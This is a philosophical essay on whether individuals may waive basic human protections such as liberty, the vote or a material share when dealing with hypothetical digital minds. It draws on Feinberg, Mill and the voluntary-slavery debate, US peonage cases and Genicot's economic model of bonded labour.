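# May individuals give up basic human protections in dealings with digital minds?

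## What a floor protection is, and what it means to give one up

A floor protection is an entitlement that every human keeps, however strong the competing claims of digital minds are. A digital mind is a computer system, whether an artificial intelligence or an emulated brain, whose interests matter morally for its own sake. No one has established that any such system exists. But some philosophers think that digital minds could one day have stronger claims than humans to resources and political power, and propose that humans keep a guaranteed minimum even then. A person might want to give up part of their own minimum, for example by trading their vote for money, or the protections of a human life for a new life inside a computer. The proposal leaves open whether the law should allow such exchanges, and whether allowing them would weaken the minimum for people who want to keep theirs.

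### Why digital minds might have stronger claims

For now the subject is largely hypothetical. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), today's AI systems have morally important interests only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported.

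In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computer systems capable of subjective experience, a narrower class than all systems with morally important interests. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that already study the topic, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible. The estimates are weak evidence about when such minds might exist, but they are a reason to plan for the possibility.

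*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) names two ways a digital mind's claim could be stronger than a human's. A super-beneficiary gains far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human. Suppose a human and a digital mind suffer the same pain for the same length of time. If the digital mind is a super-patient, its pain counts for more because of its higher moral status. If it is only a super-beneficiary, the two pains count equally, but the digital mind benefits much more than the human from a dollar or a kilowatt-hour.

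Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible. Shelly Kagan weights a being's interests by its moral status, which he thinks rises with its psychological capacities, and those capacities could in principle exceed the human range. Others hold that humans have full moral status and that nothing can have more. Shulman and Bostrom therefore base their argument mainly on super-beneficiaries, which requires only the weaker premise that digital minds can have a moral status at least equal to a human's.

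"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary. The simplest is to need less energy to live. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same supply would provide 120 times as many months of life. Computer processors also run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a mind with enough hardware might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Other ways depend on a particular theory of well-being. If well-being is pleasure, designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, they could build a mind that wants only trivial things, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Many readers will doubt that granting such a wish does anyone much good, and some theories exclude unreasonable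 preferences, but the case does not depend on that example. Needing less energy is an advantage on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status and considers the resources used to sustain them.

Numbers alone might be enough, even without exotic designs. Most experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. But their median estimate was that digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

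### A basic income that no longer feeds anyone

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, and people often propose it as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Digital minds can multiply as fast as someone can supply the hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen to a basic income if these minds had at least as good a claim to it as humans.

Suppose a state with 10 million people spends $200 billion a year on the scheme, or $20,000 each. Ten thousand digital minds then qualify on equal terms, and their number doubles every month. After a year there are about 41 million digital minds, and the stipend has fallen to about $3,900. Six months later there are 2.6 billion, and the stipend is $76 a year. That would not feed a human, though it might keep a cheap digital mind running. Humans would do even worse if the state instead gave the money to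 whoever benefits most from it, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

Even if the newcomers worked, their wages might leave nothing to tax. If their makers keep producing them until one more mind earns only what it costs to run, wages fall to that cost. The money would then have to come from whoever owns the energy, land and hardware, and the population could always grow to absorb it.

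The two remaining ways out each violate a principle that many people hold. The state could favour humans over digital minds whose need is at least as great, or it could restrict the copying of minds, which would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans. Voting raises the same difficulty, because under one person, one vote, digital minds would control transfer payments and property law if they were an enormous majority. Equal treatment in welfare payments, political equality and the freedom to reproduce are enough to produce the conflict, even for people who aren't utilitarians.

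### From a compromise share to a floor

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources. Division A gives everything to humans, B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. C is about 99.99% as good as B to a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being. They suggest that C may also be at least 90% as good as A to an ordinary human, because they expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total wealth.

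The 99.99% is arithmetic, but the 90% is a guess about how much people value riches beyond a certain point, and it depends on the growth arriving. In an economy of today's size, a 0.01% share would mean destitution. If the growth does come, each side gets nearly as good a result from C as from its favourite outcome, and avoids its worst one. Someone unsure which moral theory is right has a reason to prefer C, and so does someone who only wants to avoid a fight.

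Shulman and Bostrom consider the objection that reserving something for humans may be a new doctrine of racial supremacy. Their test is whether people would accept the same rule among humans in similar circumstances. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely limit births, so limits on copying digital minds need not be prejudice against machines. They defend the reserved share by noting that societies already pay to support minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly and the disabled, as well as white rhinos and the British royal family. These replies make a reserved share defensible as a practical compromise. They do not show that fundamental moral theory demands one, and Shulman and Bostrom do not claim that they do.

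A share for humanity is still not a floor, because Division C would be satisfied if one family held the whole 0.01% and everyone else starved. It also doesn't settle how a population that digital minds outnumber and outpace could hold on to anything, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as the harder problem. A floor protection addresses the first problem because it belongs to each person separately, but it can help with the second only if competing claims can't override it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) moves towards individual guarantees by suggesting minimum levels for everybody.

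Four entitlements make up the floor as the arguments here require it:

- life and bodily safety
- personal liberty
- a vote
- a material share, meaning a guaranteed portion of income, land or wealth

The material share protects people if their stipend vanishes, and the vote protects them if digital minds become the majority. Life and liberty need protection from a starker argument. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to give all their resources to super-beneficiaries and, once no longer useful, perish.

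### Feinberg's vocabulary for giving up a right

By definition, other people's claims cannot override a floor protection, but it does not follow that its holder cannot give it up. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the distinctions needed here in a lecture, *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). The Declaration of Independence calls the right to life unalienable, and Feinberg asked whether someone who kills a suffering patient at the patient's own considered request therefore violates a right that the patient had no power to give up. He argued that the answer depends on what "giving up" means.

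Feinberg first separated three ways of losing a right. People forfeit a right through their own misconduct, as a negligent motorist may lose a driving licence. A state annuls a right by cancelling it, with or without the holder's agreement. People alienate a right when they choose to give it up. Feinberg's example is a man who contracts to become another's permanent slave for a million dollars, paid in advance to a beneficiary or a favourite cause. The American founders thought that a murderer could forfeit the right to life, and they let governments limit rights, but they denied that a person could give a natural right away. Samuel Adams added that anyone who tried must be acting from "fear, fraud, or mistake", and that the right was in any case a gift of God and not theirs to give away. An inalienable right, then, is one that its holder cannot give up, even by free and informed consent.

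Inalienable rights are easy to confuse with mandatory ones. A mandatory right is one that its holder also has a duty to exercise, such as children's right to schooling. A discretionary right leaves the choice with its holder. Feinberg's example is the right to travel, which entitles him to go to Boston, to go to Chicago instead, or to stay at home. He thought mandatory rights reasonable enough for children but demeaning for adults, because they assume that nobody could sensibly decline the benefit. A discretionary right can also be inalienable, in which case its holder may choose never to use it but has no power to give it up.

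The finest distinctions concern waivers, in which the holder releases someone from a duty, and they turn on how long a change of mind still counts. Feinberg gives an example of each:

- **Revocable waiver.** Someone signs a living will, which releases doctors from the duty to keep them alive in certain conditions. They can change their mind at any point and cancel it.
- **Fixed-term waiver.** A community holds an annual spring rite in which men who choose to take part go into a forest with knives, clubs, bows and arrows, and hunt one another for an hour. Each gives up his right not to be killed until the hour ends, and nobody can withdraw before then.
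- **Relinquishment.** A man signs a contract that gives someone else the permanent legal power to kill him at any time, in return for a large advance payment to third parties. He may live to old age if the other party is kind, but changing his mind has no effect.

A person can also lose the thing that a right protects while keeping the right. In another of Feinberg's stories, someone locks himself in a room, throws away the key, and arranges for deliveries every morning at nine. If he tires of this at ten, he must wait twenty-three hours to regain his liberty, but he still has his right to it. Life is different because nobody can give it up temporarily. A waiver of the right to life becomes final once someone acts on it, even if it was revocable until then.

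These distinctions let Feinberg reconcile voluntary euthanasia with an inalienable right to life, since the patient waives the right without relinquishing it. He was more open than the founders to the opposing view that a free and informed adult can relinquish any right. His reservation was that, in practice, a state may never have good enough evidence that such a choice was fully voluntary. He also thought that a state could ban the spring rite without denying anyone's right to risk their life, because the rite would leave widows, orphans and a depleted population, and men might join only to escape disgrace. So a waiver can be refused because of its effects on other people or the pressure behind the consent, whether or not the holder's life is his own.

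An entitlement is market-inalienable if its holder may give it away or leave it unused but may not sell it.

### Four offers

Suppose that the floor exists, and that a rich digital mind approaches a human with one of these offers:

1. It will support the person for life, in return for lifelong obedience.
2. It will pay cash for the person's vote.
3. It will pay a lump sum for the person's guaranteed share of income, land or wealth.
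4. It will pay for uploading, which means creating a running computer emulation of the person's brain, if the person gives up their human protections.

The first offer is for liberty, and if the promise of obedience is permanent, it relinquishes that liberty in a way close to the slave contract. The second could cover a single election or every future one, and only the permanent version relinquishes the right to vote. In the third, the person might sell one year's income or the entitlement to all later income, which are very different sales. The fourth can affect every protection in the floor at once, including those for life and bodily safety.

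Such offers could be generous for the same reason that humans would need a floor. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month gives ten digital minds a year of life, a digital mind can pay far more for that energy than it is worth to the human and still benefit, so both sides may gladly agree. That is the best argument for letting people sell, but it is also the reason to worry, since a minimum that most people have good reason to sell may not last long. Someone who sells a material share may later need help from people who kept theirs, and a buyer who collects enough votes can change the rules for everybody.

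No law yet treats a digital mind as a party to a contract. Current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws prohibiting such recognition, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that courts can hold them to account. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also finds a case for such rights, but notes that digital people would have no legal protection by default.

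Companies run by AI may come sooner. Argentina's government has proposed a bill for "non-human corporations", though Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, notes that each would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The measure was still a bill in September 2026, when experts called it unprecedented worldwide, according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Delaware is exploring a company with an AI agent as its sole manager. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose this because they expect even limited rights for AI to end in human disempowerment. Under either scheme, the company would be the contracting party, whatever the status of the AI that runs it.

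So nobody has accepted any of the four offers from a digital mind. Most of the evidence about such bargains comes from dealings between humans, the oldest of which is selling oneself into slavery.

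## Selling oneself into slavery

Feinberg's example of a man who sells himself into slavery for a million dollars is a hard case because so little seems wrong with the man's consent. Nobody has threatened or deceived him, and the money goes to a cause he has chosen. A free adult may give a fortune to a cause or risk his life for it, so anyone who thinks he may not sell himself into slavery for it has to explain the difference.

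*Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick, 2014) describes a contract in which the slave takes on a legal duty to obey every lawful command of his master. The slave cannot cancel that duty, though the master can, and the master may use force to make him obey or to bring him back. An employee also takes orders, but only in working hours and about the job, and can quit, at worst owing some compensation. In its full form, the contract also lets the master kill the slave. The slave has to dispose of the payment before his service starts, because a master entitled to complete obedience could order him to return it.

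Some legal systems have recognised voluntary enslavement. Justinian's sixth-century codification of Roman law treated as a slave any free person over twenty who let himself be sold in order to share the price. Ellerman, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, notes that in the decade before the American Civil War at least six states had laws that let a free Black person become a slave voluntarily. Louisiana passed its version in 1859. Free Black people in the slave states lived under hostile laws, so these statutes are poor evidence of what anyone would freely choose.

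### The case for allowing it

Contemporary philosophers agree that enslaving people against their will is wrong, and most think slavery by consent is wrong too. Robert Nozick was an exception on slavery by consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a founding text of modern libertarianism, he asked whether a free system would let an individual sell himself into slavery, and answered, "I believe that it would." He gave no argument, and Ellerman relays a report that Nozick later accepted that some rights should be inalienable. Judith Jarvis Thomson endorsed voluntary slavery just as briefly. Frederick's list of dissenters also includes Hillel Steiner, who holds that people can waive self-ownership like any other right, and that doing so might be the best way to achieve their ends.

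Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, gives the kind of argument that Nozick left out. Kershnar argues that a slavery contract involves two rights, the right not to be enslaved and the right not to give out a benefit, and that a person can waive either. Waiving both together wrongs nobody, so the contract violates no right, and liberals who presume in favour of free contract ought to permit it. Kershnar concedes that permitting such contracts might have bad consequences, but denies that this alone gives a liberal sufficient reason to refuse. One possible use is in punishment, where an offender might agree to enslavement if the state or the victim's agent gives up its claim to a harsher punishment.

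The argument is weak because it relies on the power to waive rights. Someone who waives both rights but can revoke the waiver is an unusually obedient servant who can still leave. To become a slave, he must relinquish the rights permanently, and the power to waive a right does not by itself include the power to do that.

Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, gives the example of a poor man whose child is dangerously ill and needs a cure that costs a million dollars. A rich man who has long wanted a slave offers him that sum for his freedom, and the father wants to accept because he cares far more about the child than about his own liberty. But if courts will not enforce the bargain, he can walk away as soon as the child recovers. The rich man knows this and does not pay, so a rule meant to protect the father stops him from saving his child.

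Block, a libertarian economist, also argues from the general principle that if I cannot sell a thing, then to that extent I do not really own it. This is much less persuasive than the example of the sick child. A university degree clearly belongs to its holder, who cannot sell it. But the argument for the father depends only on the observation that enforcement can be valuable to the person the contract binds.

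Frederick's own defence, which does not depend on desperation, concerns natural slaves, people whose most fulfilling life would be one of slavery to another person. He thinks such people may exist, and sees milder versions of the tendency in monasteries, armies and domestic service. One type, the weak-willed slave, longs to serve but knows that he would quit when things got hard, so he needs a master who can hold him to it. Frederick compares him to an addict who enters a detoxification programme knowing that the staff will ignore his pleas.

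Frederick argues that people can find out whether such a life suits them only by trying it. But they can also be wrong, or change, and a permanent slave cannot correct the mistake, so he rejects the lifelong contract and would have courts enforce fixed terms of up to about five years. The master could not kill the slave, and the slave would have to give away all property beforehand, which keeps out buyers who only want to take it. The state could also require a session with a trained critic, who would check that the person had considered the alternatives and understood the risks. One of the fullest defences of voluntary slavery therefore does not extend to the permanent sale with which Feinberg began.

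### A better master than any human

The master could instead be a rich digital mind that offers to support a person for life in return for lifelong obedience. Suppose it is wiser and kinder than any human, does not die, and can enforce the contract perfectly. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* raises the possibility of "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement could build to enforce it, so that neither would have to trust the other. Such a bot would not take bribes or let the slave escape through inattention.

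Much of what people find horrifying about slavery would then disappear. There would be no cruelty, and no kind owner would die and leave heirs who sold everybody to a worse one. Mill believed that almost unlimited power over another person draws out a man's latent selfishness. As *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) explains, he was writing about husbands. His claim is about human character, which a digital mind need not share. The charge of exploitation is also weaker if the servant lives better than any employee.

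Doubts about the seller's consent would remain, but a state could address them. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg proposed that officials presume a drastically self-harming choice to be involuntary until a tribunal has evidence that the person is calm, competent and free. A stronger presumption would require stricter evidence, though some people would meet the standard.

Even the claim that servitude is always degrading looks less secure. Arneson remarks in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that being the vassal of an all-loving and perfect God would not obviously demean anyone, and that an atheist can agree. But a digital mind, however kind it is today, differs from such a God because someone made it, someone may be able to modify it, and it can change even if it lives forever. A person who has sold their liberty to it has no protection left if it stops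 being kind.

The enforcement clause is also hard to reconcile with the master's kindness. A kind master would normally release a servant who had thought hard about leaving and still wanted to go, so it would have little use for a power to drag people back. A master that insisted on this power and meant to use it would be less kind than the example supposes. Frederick's weak-willed servant is an exception, because he wants someone to stop him from leaving, but a fixed term, like that of a detoxification programme, would serve him just as well.

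### Freedom to give up freedom

The remaining arguments do not depend on the master's character. The most famous is Mill's in *On Liberty*. Mill argues that we leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves out of regard for their liberty. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty, so that reason no longer applies. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

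An obvious objection to Mill is that people give up some freedom in every contract. The philosopher C. L. Ten, whose reading Pérez Salazar discusses, replies on Mill's behalf that a slavery contract is different because it is irrevocable and removes any later choice about one's own status. Ten thinks that a contract letting the servant recover his liberty at set intervals would not be radically different from ordinary ones. But in 1871 Mill wrote to Henry George that contracts binding Chinese migrants to particular employers were a form of slavery, although they ran only for a fixed term. So permanence cannot have been his whole objection. Pérez Salazar suggests that Mill would also have pointed to the damage that servile labour does to other people in a free economy.

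The father of the sick child can reply that he does not put his future freedom first, so Mill is ranking his values for him. Mill would still let him obey the rich man every day until he dies, as long as he thinks it right. But he cannot make a promise that the police will enforce after he changes his mind. This restriction is smaller than it first appears, though the child will still die if the rich man insists on an enforceable promise.

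Mill gives two reasons for respecting people's choices, and these have different implications when the master is a digital mind. One is that a person's choice is evidence of what is good, or at least bearable, for that person. A digital mind that knew someone better than they knew themselves might have better evidence, so by this reasoning obeying it could be sensible. Mill also worries, in his *Principles of Political Economy*, that people cannot competently judge permanent commitments. That worry would shrink if the master could forecast well and explained its forecasts honestly.

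The other reason is liberty itself, which a person lacks if another mind makes all their decisions, however wisely. Frederick gives reason to doubt even that the master has better evidence, because nobody can know for certain what will fulfil someone else, and the crucial test is that person's own experience of the life. A superb forecaster would make fewer mistakes, but the person living with a mistake would still need some way to act on discovering it.

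### The self who has to live with it

Someone who sells themselves into slavery at twenty-five may still be enslaved at sixty, with different values and little memory of why the bargain seemed good. According to the later-self argument, the twenty-five-year-old has no more right to sign away that older person's whole life than to sign away a stranger's.

Feinberg's view of personal sovereignty leads to the opposite conclusion. As Arneson explains it, directing one's own life includes having authority over one's future. Young people may decide whether to save for old age. They may take up smoking although they know that older smokers tend to regret it, and they may run up debts that their older selves will think foolish. Later regret does not cancel those debts, and banks could not offer mortgages if it did.

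However, a person in debt can still decide how to live with it when older, whereas a slavery contract takes away every later decision, including any decision about whether the contract was a mistake. It is consistent to let people bind their older selves in many ways but not in all ways at once. The objection is then about how much of a person's life one contract can cover, and it does not require the odd claim that a person of sixty is literally someone else.

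Arneson rejects Feinberg's sovereignty for a different reason. He thinks each person is the steward of their life, with a duty to make something worthwhile of it, and that the state may sometimes override even a voluntary choice to waste it. He points out that people differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose, and that strict respect for voluntary choices favours those who choose well. This could count for or against the digital mind's offer, since poor choosers are the most likely to accept it unwisely but also have the most to gain from good direction. Arneson doubts that anyone has a good life under other people's orders.

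Perfect enforcement strengthens the later-self argument. Under human masters, the older self had some hope of freedom, because slaves ran away and owners died or lost interest. A deathless master with a treaty bot removes those chances, so the younger self's decision binds the older self more firmly than it could in any human society. An upload might keep running for centuries, and the decision could bind it for all that time.

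### Responsibility that stays with the slave

Ellerman thinks that consent is the wrong thing to debate. He points out that a man who commits a crime on his employer's orders remains responsible for it, and courts punish both of them. Agreeing to be somebody's instrument does not make a person one, because all he can do is decide to obey. A slavery contract nevertheless gives him the legal status of a thing. That status is false however freely he agreed to it, so the contract is void.

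American slave law made the contradiction explicit. Ellerman quotes a pre-Civil War judge who said that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things when they tried to perform civil acts. Ellerman applies the same reasoning to coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife's legal personality became part of her husband's. Coverture treated a competent woman as incompetent, though her willingness to marry did not make her incompetent.

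Block replies that the dispute is about who may use force on the slave's body, and that moral responsibility is a side issue. He adds that responsibility can be sold anyway, since a mob boss can agree to bear a hit man's penalty. But this example shows only that one person can take on another's punishment, because the hit man still did the killing.

Frederick's definition of slavery makes more trouble for Ellerman. Frederick's slave remains a person who has duties to others and answers for his crimes. A court could enforce his duty to obey without pretending that he was a thing, so his legal status would no longer be false. Ellerman could answer that a lasting duty to follow someone else's will is already a false status. He seems willing to go that far, because he concludes in *Inalienable Rights* that the same argument rules out the ordinary employment contract. Readers who think taking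 a job is permissible will want another account of what is wrong with slavery, and the most natural one is that the slave cannot quit.

Ellerman's argument applies however virtuous the master is, since someone who carries out a saint's orders is still deciding to. He allows one exception, taken from science fiction, in which a computer in the brain takes over the body at the flip of a switch and the person has no influence over what they do until someone switches it off. A digital mind that could act as a master might also be able to build such a device. Ellerman would say that the device temporarily robs people of their personhood, which most readers will find alarming. But a legal system that treated them as instruments while the device was on would be describing them accurately, so any objection would need a different argument from Ellerman's.

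### Void but not forbidden

Block admits that few libertarians share his view. Murray Rothbard, one of the movement's founders, thought voluntary slavery a contradiction in terms, because a worker is not a slave while he obeys willingly, and the arrangement is no longer voluntary once the master has to force him. The legal theorist Randy Barnett considers the right to control one's own body inalienable, because people cannot hand over control of their bodies the way they can hand over a house. So when someone breaks a contract to work, Barnett would have the court award money and not compel the work. The philosopher Roderick Long also holds that slavery contracts are void, so a person who backs out may have to return what they received but does not have to serve.

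Block objects that control is irrelevant. A kidnapped man whose spirit breaks, and who shovels coal without complaint, is still a captive. Convicted criminals keep their wills, yet states imprison them. Kinsella (2005), a libertarian legal writer, accepts much of this in *slavery inalienability economics and ethics*. He sees nothing metaphysically impossible about slavery, which requires only that the master have a right to use force against an unwilling slave. But he denies that anyone can create that right by agreement. Kinsella (2026), in *ancap joker who owns my body*, adds that a buyer would never gain direct control of the slave's body and could only threaten the slave, who has that control.

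They disagree about whether a promise made today can permit force next year against someone who by then refuses. Block says it can. He argues that the whipping remains voluntary because the slave signed a contract allowing it, which stretches the meaning of "voluntary" a long way.

A state can refuse to license force against a servant without banning the relationship. Pérez Salazar points out that Mill called the slavery contract "null and void" but did not propose to forbid people to enter it. Pérez Salazar compares this to gambling, which can be legal in a country whose courts will not collect gambling debts. Under this middle position, a person may serve a master devotedly for life, and the state punishes neither of them. If the servant wants to leave, the courts will not help the master bring them back, and the police will protect them if the master tries.

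Under this rule, the rich man will not pay for the cure. But the rule hurts only sellers who need the whole sum at once. A million dollars over forty years of service is $25,000 a year, and a master can pay that to any cause for as long as the servant stays. Barnett proposes awarding damages to a buyer whose servant leaves, which would make a large advance safer to give. But if the father left, he would owe a million dollars he could never repay, and debt has long been used to keep people at work.

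Among humans, the middle position of refusing to enforce slavery contracts works because masters need help. Roman masters could call on the authorities to catch a runaway. Block's rich man won't pay his million for a slave because he expects the police to side with the slave. A digital mind with a treaty bot might not need help. If it controlled the doors, the bank account and the only car, it could hold a person to a void contract as firmly as to a valid one. Refusing to enforce the agreement would then protect nobody, and the state would have to stop the master from enforcing it, for example by treating a locked door as false imprisonment and forbidding bots built for that purpose. Mill faced a similar problem among humans in 1871. He knew that people made the migrants' contracts even though they were legally void, so he wanted making one to be a crime.

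### Servants made willing

The same questions arise with the roles reversed. Suppose a company designs a digital mind to want above all to do its owner's laundry. When asked, it enthusiastically consents. Steve Petersen defends making such servants in *Designing People to Serve* (2012). He argues that humans do not choose their deepest desires either, but get them from their genes and upbringing. On his view, a being that loves laundry and spends its days doing it is living the life it wants, and its designers took nothing from it, because it did not exist before they gave it that desire.

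Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe built to want to die on a scientific mission into the sun. They object to giving a being with human-level moral claims so little regard for its own life. They propose that designers give such beings a proper appreciation of their own value and the freedom to explore values beyond those they started with.

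Humans can instil willingness in one another too. Mill described the wives of his day as willing slaves. Their upbringing had taught them that subjection was natural, and the law and the labour market left most of them few other ways to live. According to Pérez Salazar, Mill did not deny that a woman's decision to marry could express her settled values, but he still thought the institution indefensible.

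If an AI's eagerness to serve cannot justify its servitude because the beneficiary instilled it, then a human's eagerness cannot justify servitude either when the future master instilled it. A digital mind that hopes to become someone's master might first spend ten years shaping their wishes as their tutor, adviser or closest friend. Feinberg's tribunal would probably miss this, because it asks whether a person is calm, competent and free, and someone whose wishes were shaped by a cleverer mind could be all three. To detect it, the tribunal would also have to ask where the wish came from and who stood to gain.

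Petersen's defence of willing AI servants gives no support to human slavery contracts, because a human, unlike an AI built to serve, exists before the bargain and has a life to lose by it. A right to leave helps a human servant who regrets the bargain, but it does little for an AI designed never to want to leave. Such an AI has to be protected earlier, by limits on how designers may shape its desires.

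If a human cannot permanently sell their liberty, even to a kind master, it is hard to argue that a digital mind may serve permanently because it is happy to. That argument would need a reason why liberty matters more in humans, and the arguments against slavery contracts do not provide one. Mill appeals to the value of choosing, Ellerman to responsibility for one's acts, and Frederick to the need to learn from one's own mistakes, all of which could apply to a digital mind.

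## Signing away rights at work

Most arguments against slavery contracts concern the person who signs, but signing away rights at work may also harm other workers. Workers compete for jobs, so when some give up a right, employers may offer worse terms to those who want to keep it. The law lets workers give up some rights but not others. Workers in the United States cannot sign away the right to quit, while the European Union allows its member states to let workers opt out of the limit on weekly working hours.

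### The right to quit

On 26 December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm hand in Alabama, agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15 and planned to hold back $1.25 a month to recover it by the end of the year. Bailey left in early February without repaying the advance. An Alabama statute made it a crime to take such an advance with intent to defraud, and let a jury infer that intent from the mere failure to work or repay. The state's courts did not allow accused workers to testify about their unspoken intentions. The jury convicted Bailey, and the court sentenced him to a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay.

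This was debt peonage, the practice of compelling people to work until they have paid off a debt. Congress had banned it in 1867, even when workers entered it voluntarily. In *Alonzo Bailey v. State of Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down. Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote the opinion, thought it irrelevant that Bailey had agreed to do the work. Someone who breaks a labour contract may owe money for the loss, but the state may not force them to work. Otherwise an employer could get around the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude by paying a small advance. Barnett recommends the same remedy, damages without compulsion, for slavery contracts.

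Other southern states kept similar laws for decades. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama*, the Court did not strike down Georgia's and Florida's until the 1940s. The Florida case concerned an illiterate labourer named Pollock, who had taken a $5 advance and not worked it off. He had no lawyer and pleaded guilty because he thought owing the money made him guilty. He was sentenced to a $100 fine or sixty days in jail, and his appeal required a $500 bond.

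In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson explained why the right to quit matters even to people who never use it. A worker's main defence against bad pay, long hours or ill-treatment is to change employers. If workers cannot leave, there is "no power below to redress and no incentive above to relieve" their conditions. Jackson added that the resulting decline in working conditions and living standards also affects every worker who competes with them. An employer whose workers cannot leave can pay less and undercut rivals that must persuade theirs to stay.

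Jackson gave no figures for this effect, and the judgment did not depend on any, because the Constitution and the 1867 act already forbade peonage. His reasoning could apply beyond peonage, though. Pope observes in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor* that the Supreme Court has never settled which other labour rights the ban on involuntary servitude protects, and proposes protecting whichever ones give workers that "power below" and employers that "incentive above".

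Jackson also drew on a 1910 federal investigation, which found that the most complete system of peonage in the country had probably been in the lumber camps of Maine. Employment agents in Boston told men, many of them immigrants, that the camps were a few miles from a town. The men then had to walk as far as 60 or 70 miles into the forest and stay there for the winter. When large numbers began leaving, the lumber companies got a law passed in 1907 that made it a crime to leave, with intent to defraud, before working off their advances. Local justices convicted men without looking for evidence of fraud. The men had agreed to the work based on a false description, and the law punished them for quitting when they learned the truth.

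### How the offer of bondage removes better offers

An economist might reply that people usually have real reasons for consenting. Poor people have often chosen bondage because their other options were worse. In 1825 a British official in South India judged that debt slaves lived more comfortably than free members of their own castes. In places where governments banned bonded labour without enforcing the ban, many labourers went back to their masters. Block's father with the sick child is a similar case, since a rule against binding contracts takes away his best available choice.

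In *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (2001; published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2002), Genicot accepts that bonded labourers choose rationally and asks why their other options are so bad. In Genicot's model, peasants have no savings and earn a wage only at harvest, so they must borrow to eat in the lean season. They can borrow from a local bank or bind themselves to a landlord, who feeds them all year in return for their harvest labour.

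The bank has no collateral, so its only protection is the threat never to lend again to anyone who defaults. That threat works only if life without credit is bad enough. The landlord does not have this problem, because he can take what he is owed out of the harvest before the labourer receives anything. Once he offers bondage to everyone, a peasant who cheats the bank can turn to him instead. The bank foresees this and refuses to lend. The landlord only needs to make bondage attractive enough that the bank's threat no longer works, and the peasants then have no better choice than to accept it.

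In the paper's numerical example, the harvest wage is 2 units of consumption and the bank's cost of lending is 11%. When bondage is available, the bank lends nothing and each labourer consumes 0.88 units per season. If the law bans bondage, a labourer borrows 0.95 in the lean season, repays 1.05 at harvest and has 0.95 left. Consumption is then about 8% higher in both seasons, even though the labourers had chosen bondage freely.

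The result depends on several conditions. If harvest wages are very low, banks might refuse to lend even if bondage were banned, and bondage would then be the only way for peasants to eat in the lean season. The landlord must also have some monopoly power, while the banks compete or limit the interest they charge. Finally, he must be able to commit to his terms in advance. If he cannot, everyone expects him to give a defaulter the worst possible deal, so the bank's threat works again and bondage cannot harm the peasants.

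Genicot adds a troubling variation. A landlord who cannot commit to terms might still offer borrowers a bribe at harvest to default on their bank loans and come to him. If the bribe would be profitable, banks expect it and refuse to lend, so the landlord never has to offer it.

Genicot's paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure how often real landlords have crowded out credit in this way. It does show that a ban need not hurt people who would have signed, because the ban can change their other choices. The same reasoning applies to the father. Enforceable slavery helps him if no lender would advance money for the cure even if slavery were banned. But if lenders hold back because people in his position can always sell themselves, allowing slavery may be why he has to sell himself.

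### A hundred signatures

Bondage is an extreme case, but the economist Kaushik Basu has made a related argument about ordinary jobs. *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu 2007) starts from the principle that the state should not stop a contract between willing adults that harms no one else. Basu largely accepts this principle and thinks governments break it too often. He makes an exception for contracts that are each harmless on their own but cause harm when many people sign them.

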